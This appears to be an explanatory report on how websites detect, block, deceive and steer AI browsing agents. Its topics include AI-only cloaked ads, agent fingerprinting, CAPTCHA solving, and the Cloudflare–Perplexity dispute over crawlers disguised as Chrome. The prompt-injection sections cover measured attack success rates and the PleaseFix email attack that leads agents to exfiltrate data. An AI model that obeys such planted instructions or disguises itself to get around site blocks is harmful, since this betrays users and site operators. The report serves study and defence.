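A browsing agent would gain even more from the lie because it does run a full browser. When Chen and colleagues ran a full copy of Chrome under the name ChatGPT-User, 19.3% of sites refused it. Without that name it is simply the person's browser from the comparison, so all of those sites would open. (PARALLAX only loads pages, however. A site that watches how visitors scroll and type might still catch the agent later.)

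An operator that can't prove who it is loses access by being honest and gains nothing. Anthropic gets most of the refused pages under its own name, so it has much less reason to lie. But even an established company can be tempted. Cloudflare reported in 2025 that Perplexity's crawlers had switched to a generic browser name, and Chen and colleagues see the same incentive behind that switch.

This also makes it harder for users to switch from an agent they dislike. Someone who replaces a large company's agent with an open-source one may lose access to a fifth of popular sites, unless the new agent is disguised as a browser. Chen and colleagues recommend signed requests, which would let any operator prove its identity without owning a block of IP addresses.

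### Pages with text that only AI visitors get

An agent can detect a refusal, but if a site serves it a different page from the one people see, neither the agent nor its user has any sign of it. With search-engine cloaking, a person who clicked on the result could see that the page was not what the search engine had described. A user who reads only the agent's answer never sees the page.

Such differences were uncommon. Between 3.2% and 4.6% of sites gave the AI identities altered text, but 2.9% gave it to the unknown bot too, so only 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points are specific to AI names. Part of that is harmless, such as when sites build the page in advance for programs that can't run scripts.

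Chen and colleagues then read the suspicious passages by hand and found four sites with text that was addressed to AI systems and never sent to browsers. Two served documentation for coding agents, and one put a note for AI readers at the top of its documentation. The fourth, a major news publisher, gave all the AI identities a bank's sponsored text but gave browsers and Googlebot the page without it.

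Chen and colleagues don't name the publisher, but the earlier report they cite about it concerns Time. The magazine had begun selling such "agent ads" that summer, and Ally Bank was one of the first buyers, according to Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents*. Mobian, an advertising technology company, makes the ads. Its chief executive, Jonah Goodhart, told Digiday, "Maybe it's more important to influence the agent than even the human". He reasoned that showing a person an ad reaches one customer, while changing what ChatGPT says about a brand could reach all of ChatGPT's users.

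One Ally advertisement that Lane examined comes before the article and consists largely of questions that someone might ask a chatbot, such as "What online banks have no ATM fees?" The answers name Ally first and are vague about competitors. About a quarter of the pages he tried had an advertisement, which made up 41% to 70% of the page by size, so these pages often gave the agent more advertising than journalism. MarTech's *Time’s AI-only ads may be marketing’s next frontier* reports that The Register, a technology news site, reproduced the finding that AI crawlers got a different version.

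Time labels the advertisements as sponsored content and names the advertiser. Lane objects that AI systems often split a page into pieces and retrieve only the piece that seems relevant. The label is at the top, so a piece from the middle would contain the bank's claims under Time's name with no sign that anyone had paid for them. Nobody has published a test of how often this happens, but an agent asked to compare banks could repeat an advertisement that its user would never see on the page.

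PARALLAX could easily have missed other cases. It compares only text, so it can't detect a changed picture. The main test didn't run scripts, so it would have missed any content that scripts load. It also skipped login, cart and search pages, where a shop has the most reason to treat an agent differently. A site could also serve its special version only to verified agents, and Chen and colleagues tried just one of those, Anthropic's fetcher.

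### How much the differences change an agent's answers

A different page matters to the user only if it leads to a different answer. Chen and colleagues tested this with six downloadable language models. Each model summarised a page and answered a question about what the site offers, once from the agent's copy and once from the browser's. Another model then judged whether a user would get materially different information. Two browser copies of the same page also led to different answers in up to 25% of cases, so the researchers subtracted that rate.

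| What the agent received | Extra cases with a materially different answer |
|---|---|
| A block page or error | 83 to 100 percentage points |
| A shortened page | 61 to 78 points |
| A page with replaced text | 31 to 60 points |

The ranges cover the six models. The result for blocked pages is unsurprising, since a model can't describe a hotel from an error message. It also comes from only 38 pages, and a commercial agent might do better by trying another source or telling the user that the site blocked it. The shortened and replaced pages are more worrying because the agent has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

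Sites can also try to influence agents openly. Of the 6,648 domains that returned a page, 17% publish llms.txt, a short guide to the site for language models. Common Crawl, which publishes large collections of web pages, says the file "grants nothing and blocks nothing". But about 70 sites also use it to tell models how to describe the company, which of its pages to prefer over outside sources, or which of its products to recommend.

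To see whether this works, Chen and colleagues took 66 such instructions and wrote 118 questions that an ordinary user might ask about the sites. The six models answered each question twice, once with the instruction in the file and once without it. Without the instruction, an average of 50% of answers already agreed with it, probably because companies tend to make the same flattering claims on their home pages. With the instruction, the average rose to 56.9%. When the researchers warned the models to treat text from the site as untrusted, the instruction still raised the share by almost as much, from 46.8% to 53.5%.

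An increase of seven points is modest, and the models in the experiment always received the file, which a real agent may never open. But these were ordinary published sentences, without the tricks researchers use in laboratory attacks on agents, and a warning did little to reduce their effect. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest that an AI search service should tell users what a site has asked it to do, instead of relying on the model to ignore the request.

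## Detection experiments: recognising undeclared agents

The refusals that audits found depend on the name a visitor gives, so an agent that presents itself as Chrome avoids them unless the site can recognise it another way. In two experiments from 2026, researchers recognised such agents almost without error, but they tested on websites they had built for the purpose, with agents that weren't trying to hide.

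### FP-Agent

FP-Agent, which Wang and colleagues published in May 2026, is a program that sorts visitors by their browser's traits and by how they use a page. To train it, the researchers sent seven browsing agents to a test website to book a flight, shop and post in a forum. ChatGPT Agent and Manus run in their vendors' data centres. The other five run on the user's own computer: OpenAI's Atlas browser, Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's browser Comet, and two open-source agents, Browser Use and Skyvern. Each agent made 1,000 visits, and 56 students made a total of 546 visits on their own computers.

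Scripts on the site recorded 418 values describing the browser, such as screen size and fonts, and 50 describing behaviour, such as the time between keystrokes. Mouse movement was one of the clearest signs of an agent, because people move the pointer in a continuous path, while the agents' pointers appeared at the spot they clicked. Agents that typed left only a few thousandths of a second between keys, while people typed much more slowly and less regularly.

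The researchers trained FP-Agent on 80% of the visits and tested it on the rest. The table shows its F1 score, which is 1 if the program matches every visit to the right agent or to a person, and lower if it makes mistakes. The last column shows its score on a task that was left out of its training.

| Traits used | Familiar tasks | New task |
|---|---|---|
| Browser only | 0.82 | not tested |
| Behaviour only | 0.999 | 0.63 to 0.80 |
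| Both | 1.00 | 0.93 to 0.97 |

Browser traits alone weren't enough, partly because Atlas, Claude and Browser Use had identical fingerprints on the same Mac. Behaviour worked almost perfectly on familiar tasks but much less well on new ones, since writing a forum post involves different actions from booking a flight. (The scores cover all eight groups together, so they don't show how many of the new errors confused a person with an agent.)

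The combined scores are probably too favourable. The local agents ran on three test computers and the students used their own, so FP-Agent could have distinguished them partly by recognising the test computers. This would help less on a real site, where a customer and her agent may use the same laptop.

A detector with a perfect test score could still raise many false alarms. The test included only about 109 human visits, and zero errors in 109 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2.7%. In Packer's count, browsing agents are about 1 in 300 visitors once other bots are excluded. At a 2.7% error rate, such a site would wrongly flag about eight people for every agent that visited.

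FP-Agent's combined score also took about a minute of activity to level off, and an agent that only checks a price may have left the site by then.

Wang and colleagues also tried Cloudflare's free controls for AI bots on the same site. The controls fully blocked only Manus, and the other six agents finished their tasks. Cloudflare lists Manus as a verified bot and probably recognised it because Manus identifies itself. FP-Agent recognised all seven agents, but it had been trained on those agents on that site, and the researchers didn't test Cloudflare's paid detection.

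### How long a fingerprint lasts

*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment with six agents, 30 people and three conventional crawlers. The Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents had nearly identical connections and request headers, but each agent's behaviour again distinguished it from the other agents and from people.

Kang and colleagues saw the Claude and ChatGPT agents press a key for each character, but neither agent normally did so in Wang and colleagues' tests. The two studies may have used different products or versions, but a detector trained on data from one would rely on the wrong signs in the other.

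Vendors also change their agents without notice. ChatGPT Agent's browser fingerprint changed while Wang and colleagues were still collecting data. They found no sign that the agents were trying to evade detection, but they expect the differences between agents and people to weaken if vendors start making agents imitate people. Kang and colleagues argue that imitating a person in every respect would be expensive, but they didn't test an agent that tried, and they acknowledge that their method couldn't detect a perfect imitation.

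### Agents in the user's own browser

A site can refuse all visitors from a data centre and lose relatively few people, mainly those who browse through a VPN or a company network. It can't do the same with home addresses, which local agents share with their users. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) warns that this can make requests from Comet, which Amazon has tried to block, look legitimate to the companies that filter traffic. (TollBit helps publishers charge AI companies.)

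Even the behaviour a site observes can come partly from a human. If a customer chooses a hotel herself and asks the agent only to fill in the booking form, the site can judge the agent by only those few actions. If she is logged in and the site guesses wrong, it locks out a known customer.

Cloud agents can also hide some of their differences. According to TollBit (2025), the cloud browsers that companies such as Browserbase and Hyperbrowser rent out typically present themselves as standard Chromium, the open-source browser that Chrome is based on.

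### The decline of the CAPTCHA

In 2025 the strongest AI systems solved only about 40% of the puzzles in the public test Open CaptchaWorld, according to *CaptchaMind* (2026). Models have improved quickly since then. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten kinds of puzzle in June, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90%. Training on CAPTCHAs can also make a weaker model good at them, as in *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026), where an open model improved from 39% to 84%.

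Many newer CAPTCHAs also check how the visitor reached the answer, for example whether a slider moved in a plausible way. In June, when this check was added to eight kinds of puzzle, Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate fell from 88% to 24%, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 45%. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (Song, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that by October newer models were passing up to 80% of these puzzles. The puzzles were simulated and lacked some checks that commercial products make, but AI companies have since released stronger models, so the current figure is probably higher.

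Anyone willing to pay could already get past CAPTCHAs. Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) tested seven commercial services that solve them with software, human workers or both in *Broken Gates*. All seven passed every trial of reCAPTCHA v2, Google's checkbox and image grid. Prices across all types of CAPTCHA ranged from 10 cents to $5 per thousand.

Some mainstream agents did worse than these services. Manus failed every test, and Comet refused to fill in the login forms because doing so might bypass a security check. A CAPTCHA can therefore stop an ordinary customer's agent while letting in a spammer who spends a fraction of a cent.

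### Silent scoring

Ousat and colleagues found one of four major CAPTCHA products on 35,786 home pages. Of those pages, 67% used reCAPTCHA v3, which gives each visitor a score between 0 and 1 instead of showing a puzzle. The CAPTCHA-solving services passed it only 23% of the time on average.

reCAPTCHA's score seems to depend more on the browser's history than on who is using it. In Ousat and colleagues' tests, reCAPTCHA rejected agents in fresh browsers but accepted the same agents in a browser with a long-established account. This suggests that people who clear their cookies, use private windows or avoid Google accounts may get worse scores. The study didn't measure how often that happens, because all the visitors were agents. Unlike someone who fails a puzzle, a person who gets a low score may have no way to see what went wrong.

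Behavioural checks can also mistake disabled people for software. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) describes "human detection" as recognising patterns in how people use their devices, and lists screen readers and company proxies among the things that have changed those patterns. A blind visitor who navigates by keyboard may never move the mouse, and dictation software can enter a sentence without a keystroke. FP-Agent associates both traits with agents, and all its human examples came from undergraduates.

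### Phones that vouch for their owners

In April 2026, Google made reCAPTCHA part of a larger product, Fraud Defense. In *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA*, Zhen (2026) promises silent checks for most visitors because "friction kills conversion". Sites can ask suspicious visitors to scan a QR code with a phone to prove that a person is present.

This moves part of the test from the person to the device. In device attestation, software from the maker of the phone or its operating system confirms that the device is genuine and meets certain requirements. Google requires a fairly recent iPhone or iPad, or an Android device with Google Play Services. heise online's *Google's new reCAPTCHA* notes that this could exclude people who use versions of Android without Google's software, often for privacy.

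The developers of one such version, GrapheneOS, compare the new check to Web Environment Integrity, a 2023 plan to let websites verify browsers that Google shelved after criticism. According to CyberInsider, they also object more broadly that attestation gives Apple and Google power over which devices can reach much of the internet.

The QR check is still in preview, and visitors who can't use it can choose a visual or audio puzzle. Blind people and people without a suitable phone need this alternative, but software can use it too. Researchers had already solved audio CAPTCHAs with ordinary speech recognition.

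A successful scan also doesn't show who is browsing, because an agent could stop at the QR code and ask its user to scan it. For a large purchase, this might help by giving the user a chance to check the order, but repeating it on twenty hotel sites would be tiresome.

### Proof of work and decoy pages

Some site owners try to increase the computation that mass crawling requires instead of identifying the visitor. Anubis, a free program used by many open-source projects, makes the browser solve a small mathematical problem before it shows the page. The server sends some text, and the browser tries one number after another until the text and number together produce a code that starts with enough zeros. Finding the number takes many attempts, but the server can check it with one calculation.

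According to the Anubis notice, reproduced in the FreeBSD forum thread *What bizarre idiocy has lead to Anubus gatekeeping access to the Wiki?*, the computation Anubis requires is barely noticeable for one visitor but adds up for a mass scraper. The total depends on how difficult the problem is. If it takes one second to solve, a crawler that solves it for each of a million pages needs about 278 hours of processor time, which costs less than $6 at 2 cents an hour. That may deter a careless crawler, but not a well-funded AI company.

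Proof of work also can't separate agents from people. A browsing agent that opens one page does the same work as a person, while an on-demand fetcher that doesn't run scripts gets nothing. People with old phones wait longer. According to the notice, visitors also need to switch off JShelter, a privacy plugin that disables browser features Anubis needs. OSNews' *Anubis, tool to stop “AI” crawler abuse, gains non-JavaScript option* reports that a later version can check visitors without scripts. Anubis's developers call proof of work a "good enough" placeholder until they can fingerprint automated browsers better.

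Decoy pages waste a crawler's time and help the site's owner detect it. The owner adds a link that people can't see, which leads to generated pages full of worthless text and further links. A visitor that follows them is probably a program. Most people never notice the hidden link, but a screen reader may read it out unless the owner hides it from assistive software too. The owner must also keep search crawlers out of these pages. Agents that read a page's code instead of a screenshot can find the link, and might repeat the generated text to their users.

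### Cloudflare against Perplexity

The best-known accusation of disguise is Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, published on 4 August 2025. It describes complaints from customers who had blocked both of Perplexity's declared programs but still found their content in Perplexity's answers.

Cloudflare registered new domains that no search engine had indexed. It disallowed all automated visitors in robots.txt and blocked Perplexity's two programs by name. When Cloudflare asked Perplexity about the domains, Perplexity still described their contents. Cloudflare reported that after a block, the requests continued but were identified as Chrome on a Mac and came from changing IP addresses that Perplexity hadn't published. Cloudflare counted 3 to 6 million such requests a day, in addition to 20 to 25 million under the declared name.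 ChatGPT stopped making requests when Cloudflare gave it the same test. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the disguised traffic.

Perplexity's *Agents or Bots?* (2025) replies that a program which fetches a page to answer someone's question isn't a crawler. It compares the program to a human assistant and says that Perplexity neither stores the pages nor trains on them. It also says that most of the 3 to 6 million requests attributed to Perplexity were unrelated traffic from Browserbase, the browser rental company, and that Perplexity used Browserbase for fewer than 45,000 requests a day.

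Perplexity may be right about the count. Cloudflare attributed the requests using "machine learning and network signals" and didn't publish enough detail for anyone else to check. Many companies can rent the same cloud browsers, so it is easier to tell that a request is automated than who sent it.

But Perplexity's reply doesn't explain the test domains. Even 45,000 requests a day would be more than enough to read a few new sites that had blocked its declared programs. Perplexity's argument about human assistants might justify ignoring robots.txt for a user, but it doesn't explain why the program would need to identify itself as Chrome.

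Blocking an agent can also affect its user. In this dispute, when Cloudflare stopped the disguised requests, Perplexity answered from other sources and gave less detail. Unless Perplexity mentions the block, its user can't tell that the most relevant page is missing.

### Why agents and sites keep adapting

If a site blocks agents by name, a vendor can regain much of the lost access by no longer identifying its agent. The site then has a reason to check IP addresses and browser traits, which makes running the agent in the user's own browser or a rented one more attractive to the vendor. If the site checks behaviour, the vendor can make the agent imitate people, but moving and typing at human speed slows it down. If the site requires a phone, the agent has to involve its user.

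A site that tightens its filters against hidden scrapers can also catch undeclared agents, even if it doesn't intend to. Akamai, which sells bot detection, found eight times as much traffic from hidden scrapers as from declared AI bots at a group of publishers. Akamai's *AI Pulse* puts the ratio at nearly three to one across the company's wider data. Akamai acknowledges that some legitimate agents may end up in its "bad" category.

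A vendor could identify its agent instead of trying to evade detection, but only if sites then let the agent in. Browserbase's *Billions of agents, one internet* argues that agents will identify themselves only if sites don't punish them indiscriminately for it. Browserbase profits from automated browsing, but the audits support its point. Some lawmakers would rather force anonymous crawlers to identify themselves. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposes such bills because they would threaten privacy and useful research. EFF (2026) cites researchers who lost their accounts after using automated tools to study misinformation on Facebook.

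### Does detection have to lose?

Ousat and colleagues make a strong case that attackers can acquire the signals a silent check trusts, because ordinary people must be able to produce them too. In their tests, an established browser environment also worked for different agents, at no measurable extra cost per attempt. But they made only 20 attempts per combination. An attacker who made 20,000 attempts with one account would give the site a new signal to notice.

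Detection can also be useful without being perfect. A site should refuse a visit if the expected damage from admitting it is greater than the expected loss from refusing it. If p is the probability that the visit is abusive, B the cost of admitting an abusive visit and C the cost of refusing a legitimate one, the site should refuse when:

```
p × B > (1 − p) × C,   or equivalently   p > C / (B + C)
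```

Suppose one in fifty visitors to a hotel's room page makes a booking that earns the hotel 20 euros. Refusing a legitimate visitor then costs 40 cents on average. If a scraper does one cent of damage, the hotel should refuse only visitors who are at least 98% likely to be abusive. At the payment step, refusing a real customer costs the full 20 euros, but a fraudulent payment might cost 180, so the hotel should refuse the payment, or at least ask for another check, once the probability of fraud passes 10%.

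A detector that is far too unreliable for the room page can therefore still be valuable at checkout. The calculation also depends on whether visitors are abusive, not whether they are automated. A hotel that refuses an agent booking a room for a customer loses as much as if it had refused the customer herself. FP-Agent can recognise that agent, but the hotel can't decide from this alone whether to let it in.

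A magazine funded by advertising can refuse visitors on much weaker evidence, because an agent brings it no income and wrongly refusing a human reader costs it perhaps a cent.

Sites may also refuse too many people because wrongly refusing a visitor is harder to notice than wrongly accepting one. A fraudulent payment appears in a hotel's accounts, while a guest who fails a silent check usually books somewhere else.

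## Manipulation experiments: pages written to steer agents

A site can influence an agent through its pages, whether or not it knows the visitor is an agent. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy wireless headphones for less than 100 euros. A shop offers two nearly identical pairs, A at 80 euros and B at 88, and makes more profit on B.

The shop could add an instruction to buy B that AI shoppers can read but people can't see. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It can work because a language model receives the user's request and the page's text as one sequence of words, with no reliable boundary between commands and content. The agent may then follow the shop's instruction instead of doing the user's task.

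The shop could also try to persuade the agent, for example by listing B first and calling it a bestseller. The agent is still looking for good headphones, but it now has a reason, good or bad, to prefer B.

Or the shop could leave the descriptions alone and pre-tick a checkout box that adds 12 euros of insurance. The agent may choose A, as the user would want, and still pay 92 euros. This is deceptive design, also known as a dark pattern. *Dark Patterns and Consumer Protection Law for App Makers* (2026) describes one common type, "sneaking", as hiding or delaying information that matters to the user's decision, such as a fee that appears just before payment.

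### Text that gives the agent orders

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) reports the largest recent test of prompt injection against browsing agents. The researchers gave seven models 1,024 tasks in a closed test environment, where each page contained an injection with a specific goal. Most of the injections came from real websites. If the original text failed, other AI models studied what the agent had done, rewrote the text and tried again, for up to 64 attempts in all.

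| Model | Original text succeeded | Succeeded within 64 attempts | When the goal was a false answer | When the goal was an action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 31% | 41% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65% | 81% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 79% | 86% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 93% | 97% | 84% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95% | 97% | 91% |

The last two columns divide the results by the attacker's goal. Getting an agent to recommend headphones B would count as changing its answer, while getting it to send a message or alter a file would count as an action. The two strongest models resisted unwanted actions much better than false answers. This does little to protect someone who asked for a recommendation, because they receive only an answer.

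Vendors report much lower rates for their newest agents. According to The Decoder, no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. On a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust" to injections than GPT-5.6 Sol.

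These figures aren't directly comparable with those from *BrowseSafe++*. Anthropic tested its own software, which can include safeguards around the model, while Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested models in an environment they built. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, even if the scenarios are typical of what attackers will try.

Attackers are also more likely to succeed if they can try repeatedly, and a shop that gets thousands of agent visits has many chances to try. VentureBeat reports that in tests Anthropic published in February 2026, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the chance that at least one attack had succeeded was 78.6%. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed, so some scenarios must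 have been much harder than others.

Older results also depend on what counts as success. WASP, a widely used 2025 test of web agents, separately counts agents that are diverted towards the attacker's task at any point and agents that complete it (*Meta-SecAlign*, 2025). *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) gives a range of 16% to 86% for WASP. This range appears to be for diversion, since *ceLLMate* (2025) describes the rate of completed attacks as low.

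WASP's attacks were also rather easy to spot. In its tasks on GitLab, a site where programmers share code, the malicious text was titled "A note from a gentleman thief", and the agent could do its job without reading it. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) replaced the title and changed the task so that the agent had to read the description. A low score on the original test may therefore be due more to weak attacks than to the agent's ability to resist them.

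### What scans of the web found

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) measures how common such text is outside the laboratory. The researchers searched 1.2 billion addresses in Common Crawl's October 2025 collection for 3,963 typical phrases, then checked the matches, partly by hand, to exclude tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000.

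Two search services for internet-connected servers yielded further examples, for a total of 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. Some had more than one aim:

| Apparent aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce garbage | 8,894 |
| Protect copyrighted content or personal data | 4,093 |
| Expose visitors that are AI systems | 3,096 |
| Replace the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
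| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Just 54 templates account for 95% of the injections. The most common, used 3,504 times, is a request for random numbers. 87% of the injections weren't visible to people. Many were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends with a page and that a browser doesn't display.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues, several of whom work at Perplexity, found far more pages with a different method. They started with pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. Automatic filters had flagged about 1.1 million distinct pages as suspicious or possibly suspicious. Three AI models then voted twice on each page, and 58,036 pages got at least four of the six votes.

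We can't turn that total into a rate because the researchers don't say how many pages the agent read altogether. The total also relies on AI models' judgement, although people later reviewed a sample. But an agent opened these pages while working for someone, so they are better evidence of what users encounter than pages from a general crawl.

Google also searched Common Crawl and found mostly pranks, attempts to promote a business and attempts to keep AI systems away. One page lured AI readers to another that never stopped loading. Google saw few advanced attacks, but the category it labelled malicious grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that researchers at the security company Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains and take this as a sign of organised tools.

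Most injected instructions failed on the models tested. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 different injections, with each page in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The highest rate was 8%, for small models given only the page's plain text. Converting a page to plain text removes the code showing that an instruction was hidden, so the instruction looks like part of the article.

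Some of the low rates are misleading, however, because models sometimes failed to finish the task rather than resisting the injection. When models received a page's full HTML, they followed the injection in 1.1% of runs, but another 20.3% of runs failed, mostly because the page was too long for the model.

### Why laboratory attacks succeed more often

*BrowseSafe++* explains much of the gap, because it tested the same models on the same tasks before and after the attacks were revised. The original attacks worked at most 4% of the time, and the revised ones worked 31% to 95% of the time. The researchers' system could examine every failure, while a web page's author rarely learns whether an injection worked or which agent read it.

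A dishonest shop owner could gain the same advantage by subscribing to a popular agent, sending it to a copy of the shop and changing the page until the agent bought the headphones the owner wanted to sell. The laboratory rates are therefore a poor estimate of today's risk on an average page but a reasonable warning about a seller who is willing to do this testing.

Laboratory injections usually try to change the result of the user's task, while most of the texts on the web target programs that copy content. A text that asks a scraper for random numbers, for example, does not affect a shopper.

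The scoring method can also change how dangerous the same text appears. In a separate test by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 both recognised and followed the injection on 19.7% of pages. In the experiment with repeated attempts, the unmodified injections achieved their goals against Sonnet 5 2.1% of the time. Another model scored the first test by judging whether the agent's response or actions had followed the injection. In the second, an attack counted as successful only if the agent met every condition of the attacker's goal. This difference in scoring probably accounts for much of the gap, though the test environments also differed.

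### Documented cases

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam advertisement for "military glasses" that showed people a fake discount and fake comments. The page also contained hidden text, meant for AI systems that check advertisements, claiming that the ad had already passed review. It made 24 such attempts, hiding the text in different ways so that at least one might get through. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of this kind of attack working on a deployed ad checker.

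Researchers have shown more serious attacks on working products. *Письмо в ящике, хаос в браузере* (Antipov, 2026, in Russian) describes PleaseFix, a group of attacks that Zenity Labs presented at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. In one scenario, a user asks a browsing agent to sort their email, and an instruction hidden in one message makes the agent read private files, send data to the attacker or take over an account, even if the user never opens the message. The attacks were demonstrations and did not involve thefts from real customers.

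Some scams work on agents without hidden instructions. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) warns that scammers use AI to make convincing copies of real shops. Shopping agents often can't tell them from the originals, so an agent can follow the user's request and still send the money to a criminal.

### What a bestseller claim is worth

Persuasion is harder to judge than injection because a good agent should respond to some of it. If 10,000 people bought a pair of headphones and most kept them, that is useful information.

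In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how strongly such claims affect AI models. They showed a model two matched products and added a sentence to one of them, such as "Recommended by audio experts." They then raised that product's price in steps, up to 26% above the other's, to find the price at which the model chose it only half the time. The price difference at that point is what the sentence is worth to the seller. Each product appeared first half the time and carried the sentence half the time, so that a preference for the first option or for one of the products wouldn't distort the result.

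The study covers 113,472 choices by seven models. Six of the wording changes won at least 95% of choices when prices were equal, so they would seem about equally strong if judged only by how often they won. But their values ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price, or about 1 to 17 euros for 80-euro headphones. On the worked page, where B costs 8 euros more than A, the strongest wording would usually win the sale and the weakest would not.

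Some tests changed only the wording of a fact. The text for one product said "9 out of 10 buyers keep it", and the text for the other said that 1 in 10 returns it. The return rate is the same, but the difference in wording produced one of the largest premiums. Users gain nothing by paying more for the same return rate, so the model made a clear mistake.

The models also tended to favour whichever product was listed first. A seller may not control the order, but a marketplace does, and it could sell the top spot.

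The experiment has limits. The main models included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which are old by late 2026. They chose between two short descriptions without browsing, and real products differ by more than one sentence. The researchers also tested Jev, a model that outputs a probability instead of a written answer. Most of the sentences didn't sway its choices, but the strongest claims about popularity did.

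### Advertisements that agents notice

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) uses a more realistic setting, a mock shop that agents see as a web page. The researchers randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings and badges to tell which change caused a purchase. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), the study's main result for advertising was that agents were less likely to choose products labelled "Sponsored" and more likely to choose those the platform endorsed.

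If agents avoid products labeled "Sponsored", shops have a reason to replace the label with something that looks like an independent recommendation. Users would then lose the information that made their agents cautious.

Agents also miss many advertisements designed for people. For *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025), Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl copied a news site and filled it with banners, videos, cookie notices and paywalls. The agents never scrolled past the second screenful and ignored advertisements whose call to action appeared only in a picture. They clicked a banner only if it had a button or label in machine-readable text.

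*Are AI Agents interacting with Online Ads?* (2025) studied the same issue on hotel booking sites. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* concludes from both studies that agents respond more to structured information than to images and emotional appeals. Advertisers who want to reach agents will therefore put facts and claims in text. The user might never see the words that led the agent to click, because some of the labels that worked in Nitu and colleagues' experiment were outside the visible page.

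### Preselected extras and fake deals

*AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, November 2026) describes a test in which nine AI models made 6,156 Christmas shopping trips between them. The models fell for a plainly fake offer on 37% of the trips, and only Claude Opus always avoided it. If all nine made the same number of trips, the other eight fell for it about 42% of the time on average. Shoppers would have done better with Claude Opus than with the average agent, which is a practical argument for letting users switch.

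*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested deceptive design more broadly. It used 600 web tasks created with one dark pattern each, plus 100 tasks from real websites. The dark patterns could cause unexpected spending, unwanted notifications or a loss of privacy. They worked on agents in over 70% of tasks, compared with an average of 31% for people.

A preselected box that adds insurance to an order may exploit the way agents work. An agent tries to complete the purchase, and leaving the box ticked does so in the fewest actions. If the user asks for headphones and doesn't mention insurance, the agent has no explicit instruction to refuse it. A more specific request, such as "buy nothing else", might help, but the user would have to anticipate the trick.

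*Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) uses a similar example, in which a shop slips extra services into the customer's cart. Such a shop shows everyone the same page and doesn't need to recognise agents, so an audit that compares an agent's copy with a person's would find nothing wrong.

### Defences and their cost

The defence that takes the least extra processing is to tell the model which text comes from the page and not to obey it. Microsoft has a version called spotlighting, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Another version, which *Meta-SecAlign* calls the "sandwich" defence, repeats the user's request after the page's text to remind the agent of its task. Both add little beyond a few extra words for the model to process.

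But labels alone are weak protection. A warning barely helped in the llms.txt experiment, and recognising an injection doesn't reliably stop a model from following it either. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested 15 models as agents and found that in 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had identified it as an attack when asked directly.

A separate model can instead check each page before the agent reads it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained a small detector on 29,500 pairs of pages, in which the two pages differed only in whether they contained an injection. They compared it with large general models on other pages from the same collection:

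| Detector | Clean pages wrongly flagged (HTML) | Cost per 1,000 pages |
|---|---|---|
| Small trained detector | 1.4% | $0.18 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.0% | between $18.95 and $180.61 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 14.3% | between $18.95 and $180.61 |

The cost range covers all the large frontier models in the comparison. Opus 5.5 raised fewer false alarms than GPT-6 Astra but was less accurate overall. The small detector was the most accurate, but it had the advantage of being trained on the same kind of examples.

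False alarms matter because injections are rare. If an agent opens twenty clean hotel pages and errors are independent, the small detector has a 24% chance of flagging at least one, and GPT-6 Astra has a 95% chance. Checking all twenty would cost less than half a cent with the small detector and between 38 cents and $3.61 with a frontier model. Real pages may cause fewer false alarms than these test pages, which the researchers built from sites that had contained injections. Still, an honest hotel could lose a booking without knowing that a detector had rejected its page.

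Vendors often combine several safeguards. In the tests of Opus 4.6 that VentureBeat describes, safeguards reduced the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. PYMNTS reports that in an earlier Anthropic test of Claude for Chrome, a different attacker that combined many known techniques succeeded 1% of the time, and notes that this is still a meaningful risk. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, doesn't expect a final fix for prompt injection.

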